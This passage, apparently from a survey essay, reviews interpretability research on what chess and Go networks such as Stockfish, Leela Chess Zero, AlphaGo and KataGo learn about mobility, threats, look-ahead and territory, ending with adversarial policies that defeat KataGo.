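An experimenter could delete only positions where one side leads by more than, say, 100 of Stockfish's mobility units. This would remove the Danish Gambit position, which has a lead of 175, but leave thousands of positions with leads of 20 or 50. The network could learn from these that more mobility goes with a better score and apply the same rule to larger leads. If the program then lost little strength, mobility might be unimportant, or the deletion might not have removed the concept. A large loss would also be ambiguous, because the deletion would have removed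 many positions that were one-sided in other ways.

Rebalancing the data might work better than deleting a category. The experimenter could group positions with equal material and similar king safety, then select from each group so that the side with more mobility was no more likely to have the better score. The training data would still include every level of mobility, but mobility would no longer help the network predict the score. Well-placed pieces would also lose some of their apparent value, because they usually have more moves. The Elo loss would therefore probably overstate the value of mobility alone. Comparing the network with others trained on data rebalanced for an irrelevant feature would show how much of the loss came from the selection itself.

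### The end of the hand-written evaluation

Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation* reproduces the developers' note on why they removed Stockfish's hand-written evaluation. They had kept the code unchanged since version 12, hoping it might provide further inputs for the network or the search, but it never did. By the end, it made up about a quarter of the program, which used it only when a large difference in material had nearly decided the game.

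Stockfish's *Syzygy tablebases* dates the removal of the hand-written evaluation to August 2023 and puts it about 250 Elo behind the network. The Chessprogramming wiki dates the removal to June 2023, when Stockfish 16 came out. According to the Stockfish team's release notes, Stockfish 16.1 was the first version without the hand-written code. A second, smaller network now evaluates the easily decided positions.

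Some human design has since returned in the network's inputs. In 2026, the Stockfish team added "threat inputs" in version 18, which mark which pieces are under attack. The network learns how much each threat is worth, but it no longer has to work out the attacks from the positions of the pieces. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260614-0758* (2026) shows that developers were still working with these inputs in June. Attacks on pieces are one part of mobility, and the developers evidently found them worth supplying even to a network that now trains on more than 100 billion positions scored by Leela.

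## Leela Chess Zero: attacks, threats and future moves inside an open network

DeepMind has not released AlphaZero's network, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiments on it or intervene on its activations. They can do both with Leela Chess Zero, the open-source program whose scores helped train Stockfish's network. Volunteers' computers generate its self-play games, and the project publishes the trained networks and versions saved during training.

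Researchers have used their access to Leela's networks mainly to study threats and future moves. Of six studies from 2023 to 2026, only *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) measured mobility. It measured how much the network's preferred moves change Stockfish's mobility score. None of the six probed the activations for a mobility count.

### How Leela's transformers work

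Leela's older T30 networks use AlphaZero's design of 20 convolutional blocks. The current ones are transformers, the type of network behind language models. A transformer processes a list of items, and for Leela these are the 64 squares of the board. In T82, the network in three of the six studies, each square has its own list of 768 activations. In the newer BT4 it has 1,024. Both networks have 15 layers, and in each layer the squares exchange information through attention:

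$$o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}$$

Here $v_j$ is the information from square *j*, $s_{ij}$ is a score for how relevant square *j* is to square *i*, and $a_{ij}$ is the resulting share of attention. Each layer does this in parallel in units called heads, with 24 per layer in T82 and 32 in BT4.

In the Danish Gambit position, White's bishop on b2 attacks the pawn on g7, five squares away. AlphaZero's network needs three blocks to connect squares that far apart, but a transformer can connect them in one layer. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) cites this as an advantage over earlier networks.

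Leela's designers also supplied some chess geometry. The input to T82 marks, for each square, which other squares some type of piece could reach from it in one move. A component called smolgen, or Geometric Attention Bias, then adjusts the scores $s_{ij}$ according to the whole position. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) shows one head where this adjustment follows many kinds of piece movement early in the game and mostly king moves late. The paper also reports that a transformer with 191 million parameters made Leela more than 100 Elo stronger than a convolutional network of about the same size did.

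The released transformers trained on stored self-play games instead of generating their own. According to *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), BT4's policy head learned to match the search's visit counts, and its value head learned to predict game results. AlphaZero had the same two targets, and neither target contains a hand-written evaluation. A concept of mobility in Leela would therefore be better evidence of rediscovery than one in Stockfish's network, although the built-in geometry would have made the concept easier to learn.

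### Repeating the AlphaZero probes

Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, repeated part of McGrath and colleagues' study on 12 saved versions of a T30 network. They fitted probes to each of the 20 blocks for eight yes-or-no concepts:

- the player to move is in check
- the player can give checkmate
- the player has more material
- the player's queen is under threat
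- the opponent's queen is under threat
- the player has doubled pawns
- the opponent has doubled pawns
- both players have rooks on the same open file

A ninth set had random labels as a control. The score was 2*a* − 1, where *a* is the share of correct answers, so a probe that is right 90% of the time scores 0.8 and one that does no better than chance scores 0.

The list of concepts included neither mobility nor king safety. Rooks on an open file are related to mobility, but that concept applies only when both players have a rook on the file. Check and checkmate concern the king, but they are immediate facts. Stockfish's king-safety term also covers pawn shelter and attacks that are still building up.

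Hammersborg and Strümke publish the scores as plots and describe them as strikingly similar to AlphaZero's. The network learned to represent being in check first and threats to the queens soon after. Check probably comes first because it determines which moves are legal. The replication makes the probing method more credible, but McGrath and colleagues' results for mobility and king safety have not yet been independently replicated.

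The two researchers also trained a copy of a Leela network with a module that hides pieces the copy can do without. In a mate-in-one puzzle, the module gave a low importance score to the king about to be mated. The score rose when they moved the king to a less usual square. The copy had probably learned to predict where the king would be, so a low score does not mean that a piece is irrelevant.

### Changing the activations for a future move

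In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) intervened on T82's activations to test whether the network, without any search, works out moves that come later in a line of play.

The researchers started from 900,000 Lichess chess puzzles, each with a single winning move, and kept about 22,500 that the Leela network T82 solved but a weaker one did not. In one of them, White plays a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White mates by moving a rook to h4 on the third half-move. If the network looks ahead, its activations on h4 should affect whether it finds the knight move.

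The method is called activation patching:

1. Change one detail of the position, such as the place of a single piece, so that T82 no longer prefers the winning move while the weaker network's output hardly changes.
2. Run T82 on the changed position and record its activations.
3. Run T82 on the original position, but at one layer replace one square's activations with the recorded ones.
4. Measure how far the log odds of the winning move, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), fall.

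In layer 10, patching the square of the third half-move lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Jenner and colleagues compared this with the most sensitive other square in each puzzle, excluding the first move's square and the one they had changed, and found an average effect of only 0.55.

One attention head in layer 12 carries much of this information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Zeroing the single attention share that links these two squares, out of about 1.5 million in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A probe predicted the third move's square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained network.

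These interventions show that the network uses, and doesn't just encode, one kind of information: the best move two half-moves later in a tactical puzzle. The effects were stronger in puzzles where the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, often to capture a sacrificed piece. Such puzzles made up 83% of the selected set but only 47% of the original set, so the averages overstate how much the network relies on this mechanism in ordinary positions.

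#### Heads that follow piece moves

Jenner and colleagues also found heads whose attention closely follows the legal moves of one type of piece. They identified by inspection 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks, out of 360 heads. In each puzzle, they then blocked the heads for the relevant piece from reading the third move's square, except for the link to the square the piece came from. The log odds of the winning move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

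These heads are the closest thing to mobility that the look-ahead studies found. But a head that follows a piece's moves doesn't necessarily count them, because attention weights always add up to 1. If a knight's square spreads its attention evenly over the squares the knight can reach, and each of those squares has a value of 1, the head outputs 1 whether there are three squares or eight.

The network could get around this. If the head also attended equally to the knight's own square, and that square contributed 0, the output would be 3/4 for three squares and 8/9 for eight. Later layers could recover the count from that difference. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network does this, and they suggest that the heads serve many simpler purposes besides looking ahead.

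#### Longer lines and alternative moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) applied the same methods to the fifth and seventh half-moves in T82. The fifth half-move's square had a strong effect when the opponent's previous move had landed on the same square as the player's third half-move, and almost no effect when the fifth half-move landed where the opponent had just moved. Probes could still predict the seventh half-move slightly better on T82 than on an untrained network, and this half-move is probably near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

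Cruz found no type of puzzle in which a separate square for the opponent's move had a significant direct effect, although probes could decode those moves. The experiments give good evidence that the network uses the player's own next moves, but very little about how it treats the opponent's alternatives, which are what matter for restriction.

Cruz also selected 609 puzzles with two roughly equal first moves, each of which T82 chose about half the time. Patching the square of the first move in one line raised the odds of the other line, and patching the square of the third half-move often did too. The network therefore processes at least two continuations of a position, and the later moves in each continuation affect which one it chooses. Cruz leaves open whether this is planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

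### When safe play overrides the look-ahead

Sandmann and colleagues read a policy from each layer of T82 by switching off what the later layers add and passing the result to the policy head. They collected 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which the policy from an earlier layer favored the winning move but the final policy did not.

The network still looked ahead in these puzzles. Probes predicted the third half-move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles it solved. In some of the forgotten puzzles, the winning move still ranked first just before the last layer, and patching showed that the third half-move's square had an effect. Cutting the link in layer 12 moved the winning move out of first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, while cutting all the head's other links did so in only 9.8%.

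The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to a learned preference for safe play. To test it, they used Stockfish 8's evaluation terms, including mobility, space, threats and king safety. For a concept *c*, they calculated the average change that a layer's policy would bring about:

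$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,[c(s_m) - c(s)]$$

Here $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability that layer $\ell$ gives to move *m*, *s* is the current position and $s_m$ is the position after *m*. If a policy gave a 70% probability to a move that raised mobility by 20 units and 30% to one that lowered it by 10, its score for mobility would be 14 − 3 = 11.

Over 10,000 positions from computer games, the later layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats, and favoured attacking moves less. Sandmann and colleagues publish curves for mobility and space but don't discuss them separately. Even a clear rise for mobility would be hard to interpret, because developing a piece raises the mobility score whatever the reason for the move.

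#### Steering against safety

Sandmann and colleagues next looked for the direction in a layer's activations that most increases the final policy's score for a concept, then shifted the activations along or against it. The largest gain came from reducing the weight on the opponent's threats at layer 13. This raised the share of 10,000 ordinary puzzles that the network solved from 88.6% to 92.4% and recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

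This is good evidence that a preference related to threats overrides the tactical solution. The evidence for king safety is weaker. Steering against the safety of the player's own king helped only in the last layers, where it reached 90.9%. Concepts that distinguish captures, checks and sacrifices from other moves tended to steer better. Threats had a larger effect than this tendency predicts, while the effect of the player's own king safety was only slightly larger than predicted.

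The team also steered the network along the mobility terms. Concepts outside the safety group generally had smaller and less consistent effects. In 200 random splits of the puzzles, the best setting on one half always belonged to a safety concept. Even a larger effect for mobility would not have shown that the network contains a mobility measure, because the method chooses each direction for its effect on the moves. It could find a direction that favours mobile positions even in a network that never computes mobility.

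The preference for safety is useful in normal play. When the policy chose moves without search, the last layer raised its rating from 1670 to 2268. The preference fails in puzzles because they are mostly exceptions to rules that work elsewhere. A preference for keeping options open could also explain why a network avoids sacrifices, since a failed sacrifice is hard to undo, but Sandmann and colleagues did not test any measure of the number of good continuations.

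### One future move and many futures

Representing a future move is different from valuing many possible futures. Suppose White has one winning line in position A and three in position B. A player who always finds the best line would consider both positions won, but a measure of open options would be higher for B. Like position A, each of Jenner and colleagues' puzzles has a single winning move, so their results cannot show whether the network would value B more.

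Cruz's puzzles have two good lines, but the experiment measured the choice between them. The policy's probabilities must add up to 1, so weakening one line strengthens the other in any network that ranks moves. To test whether the network values open options, a researcher could disrupt its internal representation of the second line, leave the first intact, and check whether the value head's forecast falls. A fall would mean that having the second line had raised the forecast.

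Sandmann and colleagues' data on the value head come closer to this question. They compared the forecast for a position with an average of the forecasts after each legal move, weighted by the policy's probabilities:

$$\hat{V}(s) = \sum_m \pi(m)\,V(s_m)$$

For forgotten puzzles, the value head gave the player to move a 21.6% chance of winning. The average of its forecasts after each possible move, weighted by the move's probability, was 23.0%. The winning move had an average probability of 16.9% and led to positions with a forecast of about 76%, so it contributed 12.8 points of the 23.0. If a second move with the same probability and forecast replaced moves that never win, the weighted average would rise to 35.8%.

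A value head that matches this average favours positions with several good moves, as AlphaZero's averaging search does, without any separate measure of options. The match is only approximate, with a direct forecast of 63.0% and an average of 70.4% for solved puzzles. Both figures are averages over many puzzles, and Sandmann and colleagues did not vary the number of good moves while keeping the best one equally strong.

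### Features for attacks and piece movement

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Unlike a probe, it doesn't require researchers to define a concept in advance. They look at the positions that activate each feature most, then try to describe what the feature responds to.

*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024) applied this method to a convolutional Leela network. As in Schut and colleagues' work on AlphaZero, the data paired good continuations with worse ones from the same position. Training encouraged one group of features to stay the same across each pair and another to differ.

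Poupart describes two hand-picked features that seem to respond to the safety of pieces and the king, and to rook threats, respectively. As a check, Poupart fitted a probe to tell good continuations from worse ones using the features. The probe's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.57 with only the features meant to differ between good and worse continuations, and 0.58 with all of them. Guessing would give about 0.5 on a balanced set, so the features hardly capture what makes a continuation good. Poupart did not measure mobility.

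#### Rules for checking features in BT4

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained sparse substitutes for both main parts of every layer in BT4. Transcoders imitate the part that processes each square separately, and sparse attention modules imitate the part that exchanges information between squares. Each substitute has 16,384 features, with 30 active per square.

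They then wrote and tested a rule for each selected feature. In the table, precision is the share of a feature's activations that fit the rule, and recall is the share of rule-fitting squares where the feature is active.

| Squares the feature responds to | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Those the player's knight can reach | 100% | 61.3% |
| Those the player's bishop can reach | 98.7% | 85.8% |
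| Those next to the player's king | 100% | 54.9% |
| Those an enemy rook defends along its rank | 99.3% | 23.8% |
| Those near the enemy king where the queen can give check | 83.5% | 33.1% |
| Those where an enemy rook or queen could give check within two moves | 98.3% | 39.5% |
| Those where the enemy queen threatens mate in one | 67.0% | 10.0% |

These features cover much of the input to Stockfish's mobility and king-safety terms, including the squares a piece can reach, the squares an enemy piece guards and the places where a check is possible. But Lin and colleagues did not measure a mobility count or look for a feature that adds up reachable squares. The substitutes are also incomplete, since some explain little more than 60% of the variance in the layer they approximate.

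#### Interventions on control of a square

Lin and colleagues tested some of the features in a position where White's queen, supported by a bishop on d3, can give mate by capturing on h7. BT4 gave this move a probability of only 28.8%. Three features carry information about the bishop's control of h7 from the bishop's square to h7. Cutting their links lowered the probability to 23.4%, and a stronger intervention against the same features lowered it to 0.7%.

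A different feature marks squares that Black's rook defends. It was active on g7 but not on h7, which the rook does not defend. When Lin and colleagues copied the activation from g7 to h7, the network's probability for the mating move dropped from 28.8% to 9.3%, as if the rook defended h7.

The change went in the direction expected from the feature's description, which is direct evidence that the network uses information about which squares each side controls. However, this is a single case study, and one of its results is harder to explain. Removing the feature that detects White's own pawn on g2 raised the probability of the mating move to 90.6%, although that pawn plays no part in the mate. Lin and colleagues think the network had overestimated White's defensive needs.

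They also compared the 100 most influential features for the network's two preferred moves in many positions. On average, the two sets shared 7.1% of their combined features, compared with 0.2% for random sets. The figure was 1.6% when the network clearly preferred one move and 8.4% when it did not. Candidate moves therefore depend on mostly separate features. This is consistent with a network that evaluates several continuations side by side, but it does not show whether any later step measures how many of them are good.

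### Features in a model of human play

Maia-3 has the same general design as Leela's transformers, but it learned to predict the moves of people playing on Lichess. Anything it represents may come from human habits, so it is not evidence of what self-play learners rediscover. Monroe and colleagues trained a transcoder with 8,192 features on Maia-3 and found many that respond to forks and pins, but they did not measure mobility. A pin restricts a piece directly, because moving it would expose a more valuable piece behind it.

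Maia-3 also takes a player's Elo rating as an input, so a researcher can change the level of play that it imitates without changing its weights. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, did this in steps of 100 from 700 to 2500. At each level, Litman removed each of the 128 attention heads in turn and measured the change $m_\ell$ in a move's score from the heads in layer $\ell$. The average depth of the computation is then

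$$\text{depth} = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, m_\ell}{\sum_\ell m_\ell}$$

The depth would be 4 if layers 2 and 6 had equal effects, and 5 if the effect of layer 6 then tripled. Litman studied forks that attack the king and queen at once. From the lowest rating to the highest, the depth increased by 0.88 layers for knight forks and by 0.52 to 0.55 for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. It also increased for quiet moves and blunders, so a higher rating shifts the computation deeper in general, but more for knight forks.

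One head in layer 5 attends to squares a knight's move apart, much like the knight heads in Leela. Together with a head in layer 7, it accounted for 30% of the total effect on knight forks at a rating of 2500. Litman did not measure mobility. The heads' importance in forks suggests that the network uses at least some of its information about where knights can go to find double attacks, which a count of available moves would not detect.

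## Go: territory and influence in programs and networks

A Go board has 361 points, and players can place a stone on almost any empty one. *Learning to Evaluate Go Positions Via Temporal Difference Methods* (2001) puts the average number of choices at around 200 per turn. Each new stone takes one point away from both players, so after 100 stones without a capture, each player has about 261 legal moves. Chess programs usually score mobility as the difference between the two sides' move counts, but in Go this difference stays close to zero whoever is winning.

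A Go stone stays where it is, but it helps its owner's later moves nearby. The player can connect new stones to it or use it to surround territory or attack. Influence functions quantify this help. Like mobility terms, they add up the effects of each side's pieces on surrounding points and compare the two totals.

### Influence and territory on a small board

*Computer Go* (Bouzy and Cazenave, 2001) reports that the earliest Go programs relied entirely on influence functions. Albert Zobrist wrote the first one to beat a person, an absolute beginner, around 1969. In *Complex Preprocessing for Pattern Recognition*, he calls the method "smearing" and compares it to heat flow. Each black stone starts at +50, each white stone at −50 and each empty point at 0. In every round, each positive point adds 1 to its neighbours and each negative point subtracts 1 from them.

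Bouzy, in *Mathematical morphology applied to computer go*, argues that this method recognises influence but not territory, and adds a second operation to fix that:

- **Dilation** is close to one of Zobrist's rounds. A point gains 1 for each neighbour of its own colour, but it doesn't change if it touches the other colour.
- **Erosion** reverses the process. A point loses 1 for each neighbour that is at zero or belongs to the other colour, and stops at zero.

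Suppose a 5 × 5 board has two black stones in the middle row with one empty point between them. The stones start at 128, the value in GNU Go's *Another approach to Moyos*. After the first dilation, the point between them is at 2, because it touches both stones, and their other neighbours are at 1. The left grid shows the values after a second dilation, and the right grid shows them after three erosions:

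$$\begin{pmatrix} 0&1&0&1&0\\ 2&2&3&2&2\\ 2&132&4&132&2\\ 2&2&3&2&2\\ 0&1&0&1&0 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0&0&0\\ 0&0&0&0&0\\ 0&132&4&132&0\\ 0&0&0&0&0\\ 0&0&0&0&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

After the dilations, Black has influence on 17 of the 23 empty points. After the erosions, only the point between the stones is left, and the program counts it as territory. If the right-hand stone were white, the whole middle column would stay at 0 under Zobrist's method, because the positive and negative contributions would cancel.

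Bouzy chose the number of erosions so that a lone stone produces no territory. With *d* dilations, this takes *d*(*d* − 1) + 1 erosions, so two dilations need three erosions. GNU Go used five dilations and 21 erosions for territory. Five dilations and only ten erosions gave a *moyo*, a loose framework that may become territory, and four dilations with no erosions gave a still wider "area". These concepts therefore differed only in their numbers of dilations and erosions.

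Bouzy judged from test positions that the method finds nearly the same territories as human players, but reports no error rate. Researchers who probed chess networks could use Stockfish's well-tested definition of mobility, but Go programmers never settled on one formula for influence. In Go Intellect, a stone's influence halves with each step, so its influence at the fourth point is an eighth of its influence at the first. In Many Faces of Go, it falls only to a quarter over the same distance.

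A convolutional network could also easily compute Zobrist's map in its first few layers, because each of the four rounds uses only a point and its neighbours, as a small convolution does. Researchers who found such a map in a Go network would therefore learn little about how the network judges distant stones.

### How GNU Go used influence

GNU Go's programmers later replaced Bouzy's method in most of the program because they could not tune it. The GNU Go manual explains how the newer influence function, in which influence spreads from living stones and fades with distance, feeds into territory. If White's total influence at a point is *w* and Black's is *b*, the first estimate is

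$$\text{value} = \left(\frac{w-b}{w+b}\right)^3$$

A value of 1 means a point is certain to be White's territory, and −1 means it is certain to be Black's. If White has three times as much influence as Black, the value is 0.5³ = 0.125 points. With nine times as much, it is 0.8³ ≈ 0.51. The program then reduces the value where both sides have little influence, especially away from the corners and edges. It also lowers each point's value to the smallest value among its neighbours, which shrinks areas that are open on several sides.

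To judge a move, GNU Go estimates the territory before and after it, assuming in both cases that the opponent plays next, and takes the difference. It also uses influence to judge whether a group is safe. A group with a moyo of 25 points counts as alive without further analysis, while one with a moyo of 5 counts as weak, even if the program's search finds no way to kill it.

Of these measures, GNU Go's escape score comes closest to measuring open options. For each group, the program finds the points exactly four steps away that the group can reach without passing next to enemy stones. An empty point counts for 0 to 4, depending on the opponent's influence there, and a friendly group counts for up to 6. The program adds these values, then halves the total if the opponent has loosely surrounded the group or sets it to zero if the opponent has fully surrounded it. The score combines the number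 of ways out with their quality, while a count of legal moves ignores quality. According to the manual, the score tends to be too optimistic.

### Influence in the games of AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor of AlphaZero that played only Go. It started by playing random moves, learned without human games, and took only the positions of the stones as input. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

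The paper lists the Go concepts that AlphaGo Zero learned, including influence, territory and *sente* (the initiative), "all discovered from first principles". It learned ladders much later, which surprised the team. In a ladder, one player chases a group diagonally across the board, threatening to capture it with each move. Beginners learn ladders early because the pattern repeats and they only have to check whether a stone further along blocks the path. A program without that shortcut has to follow the chase for dozens of moves.

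The main evidence is the opening 80 moves of three self-play games and a timeline of when the program first played five corner sequences known from human games. By the team's account, the program played greedily for captures after 3 hours of training, like a beginner. After 19 hours, its play showed the fundamentals of influence and territory, and after 70 hours the game was balanced and involved several battles.

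None of this measures influence, which the team saw in the games much as a commentator once saw mobility in the play of the chess engine Ferret, which had no concept of mobility. The claim about territory is safer, because a program that ignored territory, which decides the score, could not win. The claim about ladders is also easier to check, because a player who misreads a ladder loses stones.

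#### Early corner territory

Influence and territory often conflict in the corners. A player can play on the 3-3 point, on the third line from both edges, to take a corner that the opponent has begun to claim. The opponent then gets a wall facing the rest of the board. Players had long thought this a bad exchange early in the game because the wall gave the opponent too much influence.

Baker and Hui (2017), in *Innovations of AlphaGo*, describe how AlphaGo changed that view. It invaded early but left out some of the usual exchanges, which made the corner slightly less secure but gave the opponent less influence. AlphaGo could still either escape along the side or finish the corner sequence later. Leaving the corner unsettled was therefore valuable partly because it kept options open.

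In one of Baker and Hui's examples, AlphaGo let White take three corners in return for influence across the board, so it did not simply value influence less than people did. In another example, it played six stones along the second line for only four points of territory. These moves gave White strength and influence but kept White's stones separated, and AlphaGo slowly wore down that influence. Baker and Hui write that influence cannot be measured exactly and that its value depends entirely on context. The developer Matthew Lai made a similar point about mobility in AlphaZero's chess.

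DeepMind staff selected these few games, and this version of AlphaGo had first trained on human games. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, yet after 47 hours the 3-3 invasion was its most frequent corner sequence, though it later preferred a new variation. A program can therefore learn the invasion from self-play alone. The frequencies do not show how the program weighed the corner against the wall.

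### Probing for words that commentators use

Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, trained linear probes to predict from a network's activations on a position whether the comment on that position contained a given Go term. They collected 10,000 games that volunteer reviewers had annotated for weaker players, and used the 9,524 on full-size boards, which had 458,182 comments.

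The team compared a network that had learned to imitate the moves in 228,000 games with ELF OpenGo, an open-source program that learned through self-play in the same way as AlphaGo Zero. The table gives each probe's score at its best layer. A score of 0.74 means that 74% of the time, the probe ranks a position whose comment uses the word above one whose comment does not. Guessing would score 0.5.

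| Word | Meaning | Imitation network | Self-play network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | attack on a stone approaching a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Moyo | framework of possible territory | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Influence | long-range effect of stones | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Wall | stones in a row | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Territory | controlled empty space | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Sente | initiative | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Aji | possibilities left in a position | 0.63 | 0.66 |
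| Up | towards the centre | 0.56 | 0.58 |

Tomlin and colleagues wrote no rule for influence, so the probe predicts whether a reviewer mentioned it, not whether a player has it. Reviewers leave out what seems obvious and discuss moves that nobody played. The team did write rules for cuts, eyes, ladders and walls, and probes for these patterns averaged 0.96 on the imitation network and 0.98 on ELF OpenGo, compared with 0.68 and 0.70 for the 30 words. The low score for "territory" is therefore weak evidence that the networks lack the concept.

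The higher scores for "influence" and "moyo" are also hard to interpret. Reviewers probably use both words most often in the opening, when much of the board is still empty. A probe that detected only the stage of the game would then do better than chance. "Fuseki", which means the opening, scored 0.85 and 0.84. Scoring the probes within narrow ranges of move numbers would test this explanation.

Of the 30 words, "aji" is the closest in meaning to keeping options open. It refers to possibilities that remain around stones, even stones that look lost, and that a player may use later. Its modest score gives little reason to think that the networks track such possibilities, but the same noise in the comments affects this score.

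The two networks' scores had a correlation of 0.97 across all the words. This could mean that self-play led ELF OpenGo to much the same concepts that the other network learned from people. It could also reflect how the comments use the words. "Up" has everyday meanings and would be hard to predict from any network, while "pincer" describes a simple corner pattern and would be easier. Such large differences in difficulty would produce a high correlation even if the two networks worked quite differently.

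Probes detected the rule-based patterns best from early layers and the words best from later ones, which suggests that the networks compute something related to the words instead of just passing on the positions of the stones. Probes also did significantly better on the imitation network than on an untrained copy. Tomlin and colleagues do not claim that either network uses the information. Ladders had by far the lowest scores of the four patterns, which is consistent with AlphaGo Zero learning them late in training.

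A more direct test would fit probes to GNU Go's influence values, which describe the position itself, much as McGrath and colleagues fitted probes to Stockfish's mobility score.

### KataGo learns who will own each point

In KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, territory is part of the training. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, explains that the network predicts who will own each point at the end of the game, as well as the usual move probabilities and result. The rules supply the correct answers once a self-play game is over. On a board *b* points wide, the extra loss is

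$$L_{\text{own}} = -\frac{1.5}{b^2}\sum_{\ell}\sum_{p} o(\ell,p)\,\log \hat{o}(\ell,p)$$

Here $o(\ell,p)$ is 1 if player *p* ends up owning point $\ell$, 0 if not and 0.5 if the players share it, and $\hat{o}$ is the network's prediction. Suppose the network misjudges a region of 40 points on a full-size board, giving the true owner of each point a probability of 10%. Those points add 40 × 2.30 × 1.5 / 361 ≈ 0.38 to the loss. If the probability were 80%, they would add 0.04.

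Wu suggests that this helps because it shows the network where it went wrong. If a player loses a game because of one misjudged region, the result alone doesn't identify the region, but the ownership loss is large there.

To measure the benefit, Wu trained a version without the ownership and score predictions for about two days. It reached 1,139 Elo, compared with 1,329 for the full version after the same amount of self-play, so it would be expected to score about 25% against the full version. It also needed about 1.65 times as much training to reach the same strength. Wu removed both kinds of prediction together, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of ownership. ELF OpenGo reached superhuman strength with AlphaZero's method, which doesn't use these predictions, so they speed up learning but aren't essential.

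KataGo is trained to predict who will own each point at the end of the game, so finding territory in it with a probe would only confirm that the training had worked. However, this training target is a weaker hint than a hand-written mobility term would be in chess, because final ownership follows from the rules and determines the score, whereas mobility is a programmer's idea about what helps a player win. KataGo still had to learn which stones affect distant points, which corresponds to influence.

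Wu also gave KataGo some other human help. Its inputs mark how many liberties (adjacent empty points) a group has, up to three, and which stones the opponent can capture in a ladder, a concept that AlphaGo Zero was slow to learn. A version that lacked both these inputs and two small Go-specific adjustments reached only 1,168 Elo.

KataGo's forecast for each point and GNU Go's estimate of territory both range from −1 to 1, so researchers could compare them on the same positions to see where the learned forecast differs from the formula. In the opening, any difference would show how KataGo evaluates influence that has not yet become territory.

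### Measuring how stones work together

In GNU Go's influence map, the contributions of separate stones simply add up, except where stones block the spread. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, measured the effects in KataGo's value network that such a sum misses. For a set of stones *S*, they calculated

$$I(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(x_T)$$

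where $v(x_T)$ is the log odds that White wins when only the stones in *T* remain from the set under study. Suppose one white stone by itself raises the log odds from 0 to 0.3, another raises them to 0.2, and both together raise them to 1.1. Their interaction is 1.1 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.6, the part that depends on having both.

Zhou and colleagues chose ten stones in each position and left the others in place. Ten stones form 1,024 possible sets, and 80–85% of the interactions were negligible. Most of the strong ones involved many stones, which makes them hard to transfer to other positions. This may be partly due to the method, because removing stones can leave one side with far more than the other. Such boards are rare in real games, and the team found that the network's estimates for them are biased. The researchers adjusted for this bias and showed the resulting patterns to professional players.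 Many patterns fitted the players' understanding of the game, and a few contradicted it.

Ling, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining AlphaGo*, used a method that addresses long-range effects more directly. They trained smaller networks to imitate ELF OpenGo's value network from only part of the board, either 13 × 13 or 10 × 10 points, and approximated the full network with a weighted sum of their outputs. If a new stone works mainly with its neighbours, a network given only the surrounding region should account for most of its effect. But even a 13 × 13 region cannot include two opposite corners of the 19 × 19 board, so the method could miss the most distant effects, which distinguish influence from local fighting.

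### Where the learned concept breaks

A program can judge territory well in ordinary games and still fail in unusual ones. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program to beat a fixed version of KataGo. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary won more than 97% of games even when KataGo searched enough to be superhuman. With 10 million search steps per move, KataGo still lost 72% of games.

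The adversary loses to amateurs but beats KataGo. It gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around some of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo fails to defend the ring in time and loses the whole group. Human experts have learned to use the same attack, which also works against other superhuman programs.

Whether a group is alive determines who owns the points around it, so this is also a failure to judge territory. People can judge a ring like any other group, by counting its liberties and checking whether it can live. KataGo evidently learned something that gives the right answer for ordinary groups but not for rings.

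Probe scores could easily hide such a gap. If one position in 1,000 contained a threatened ring, a probe for safe groups could be right 99.9% of the time and wrong about every ring. Researchers would see the problem only if they tested rings separately.

Wang and colleagues found that an earlier adversary, which exploited the scoring rules, won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too soon. The adversary had left stones scattered in KataGo's area. Human players would probably have agreed that these stones were dead, so passing was close to human convention. But the computer rules KataGo was using gave it no points for that area because the stones were still there.

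#### Attempts at repair

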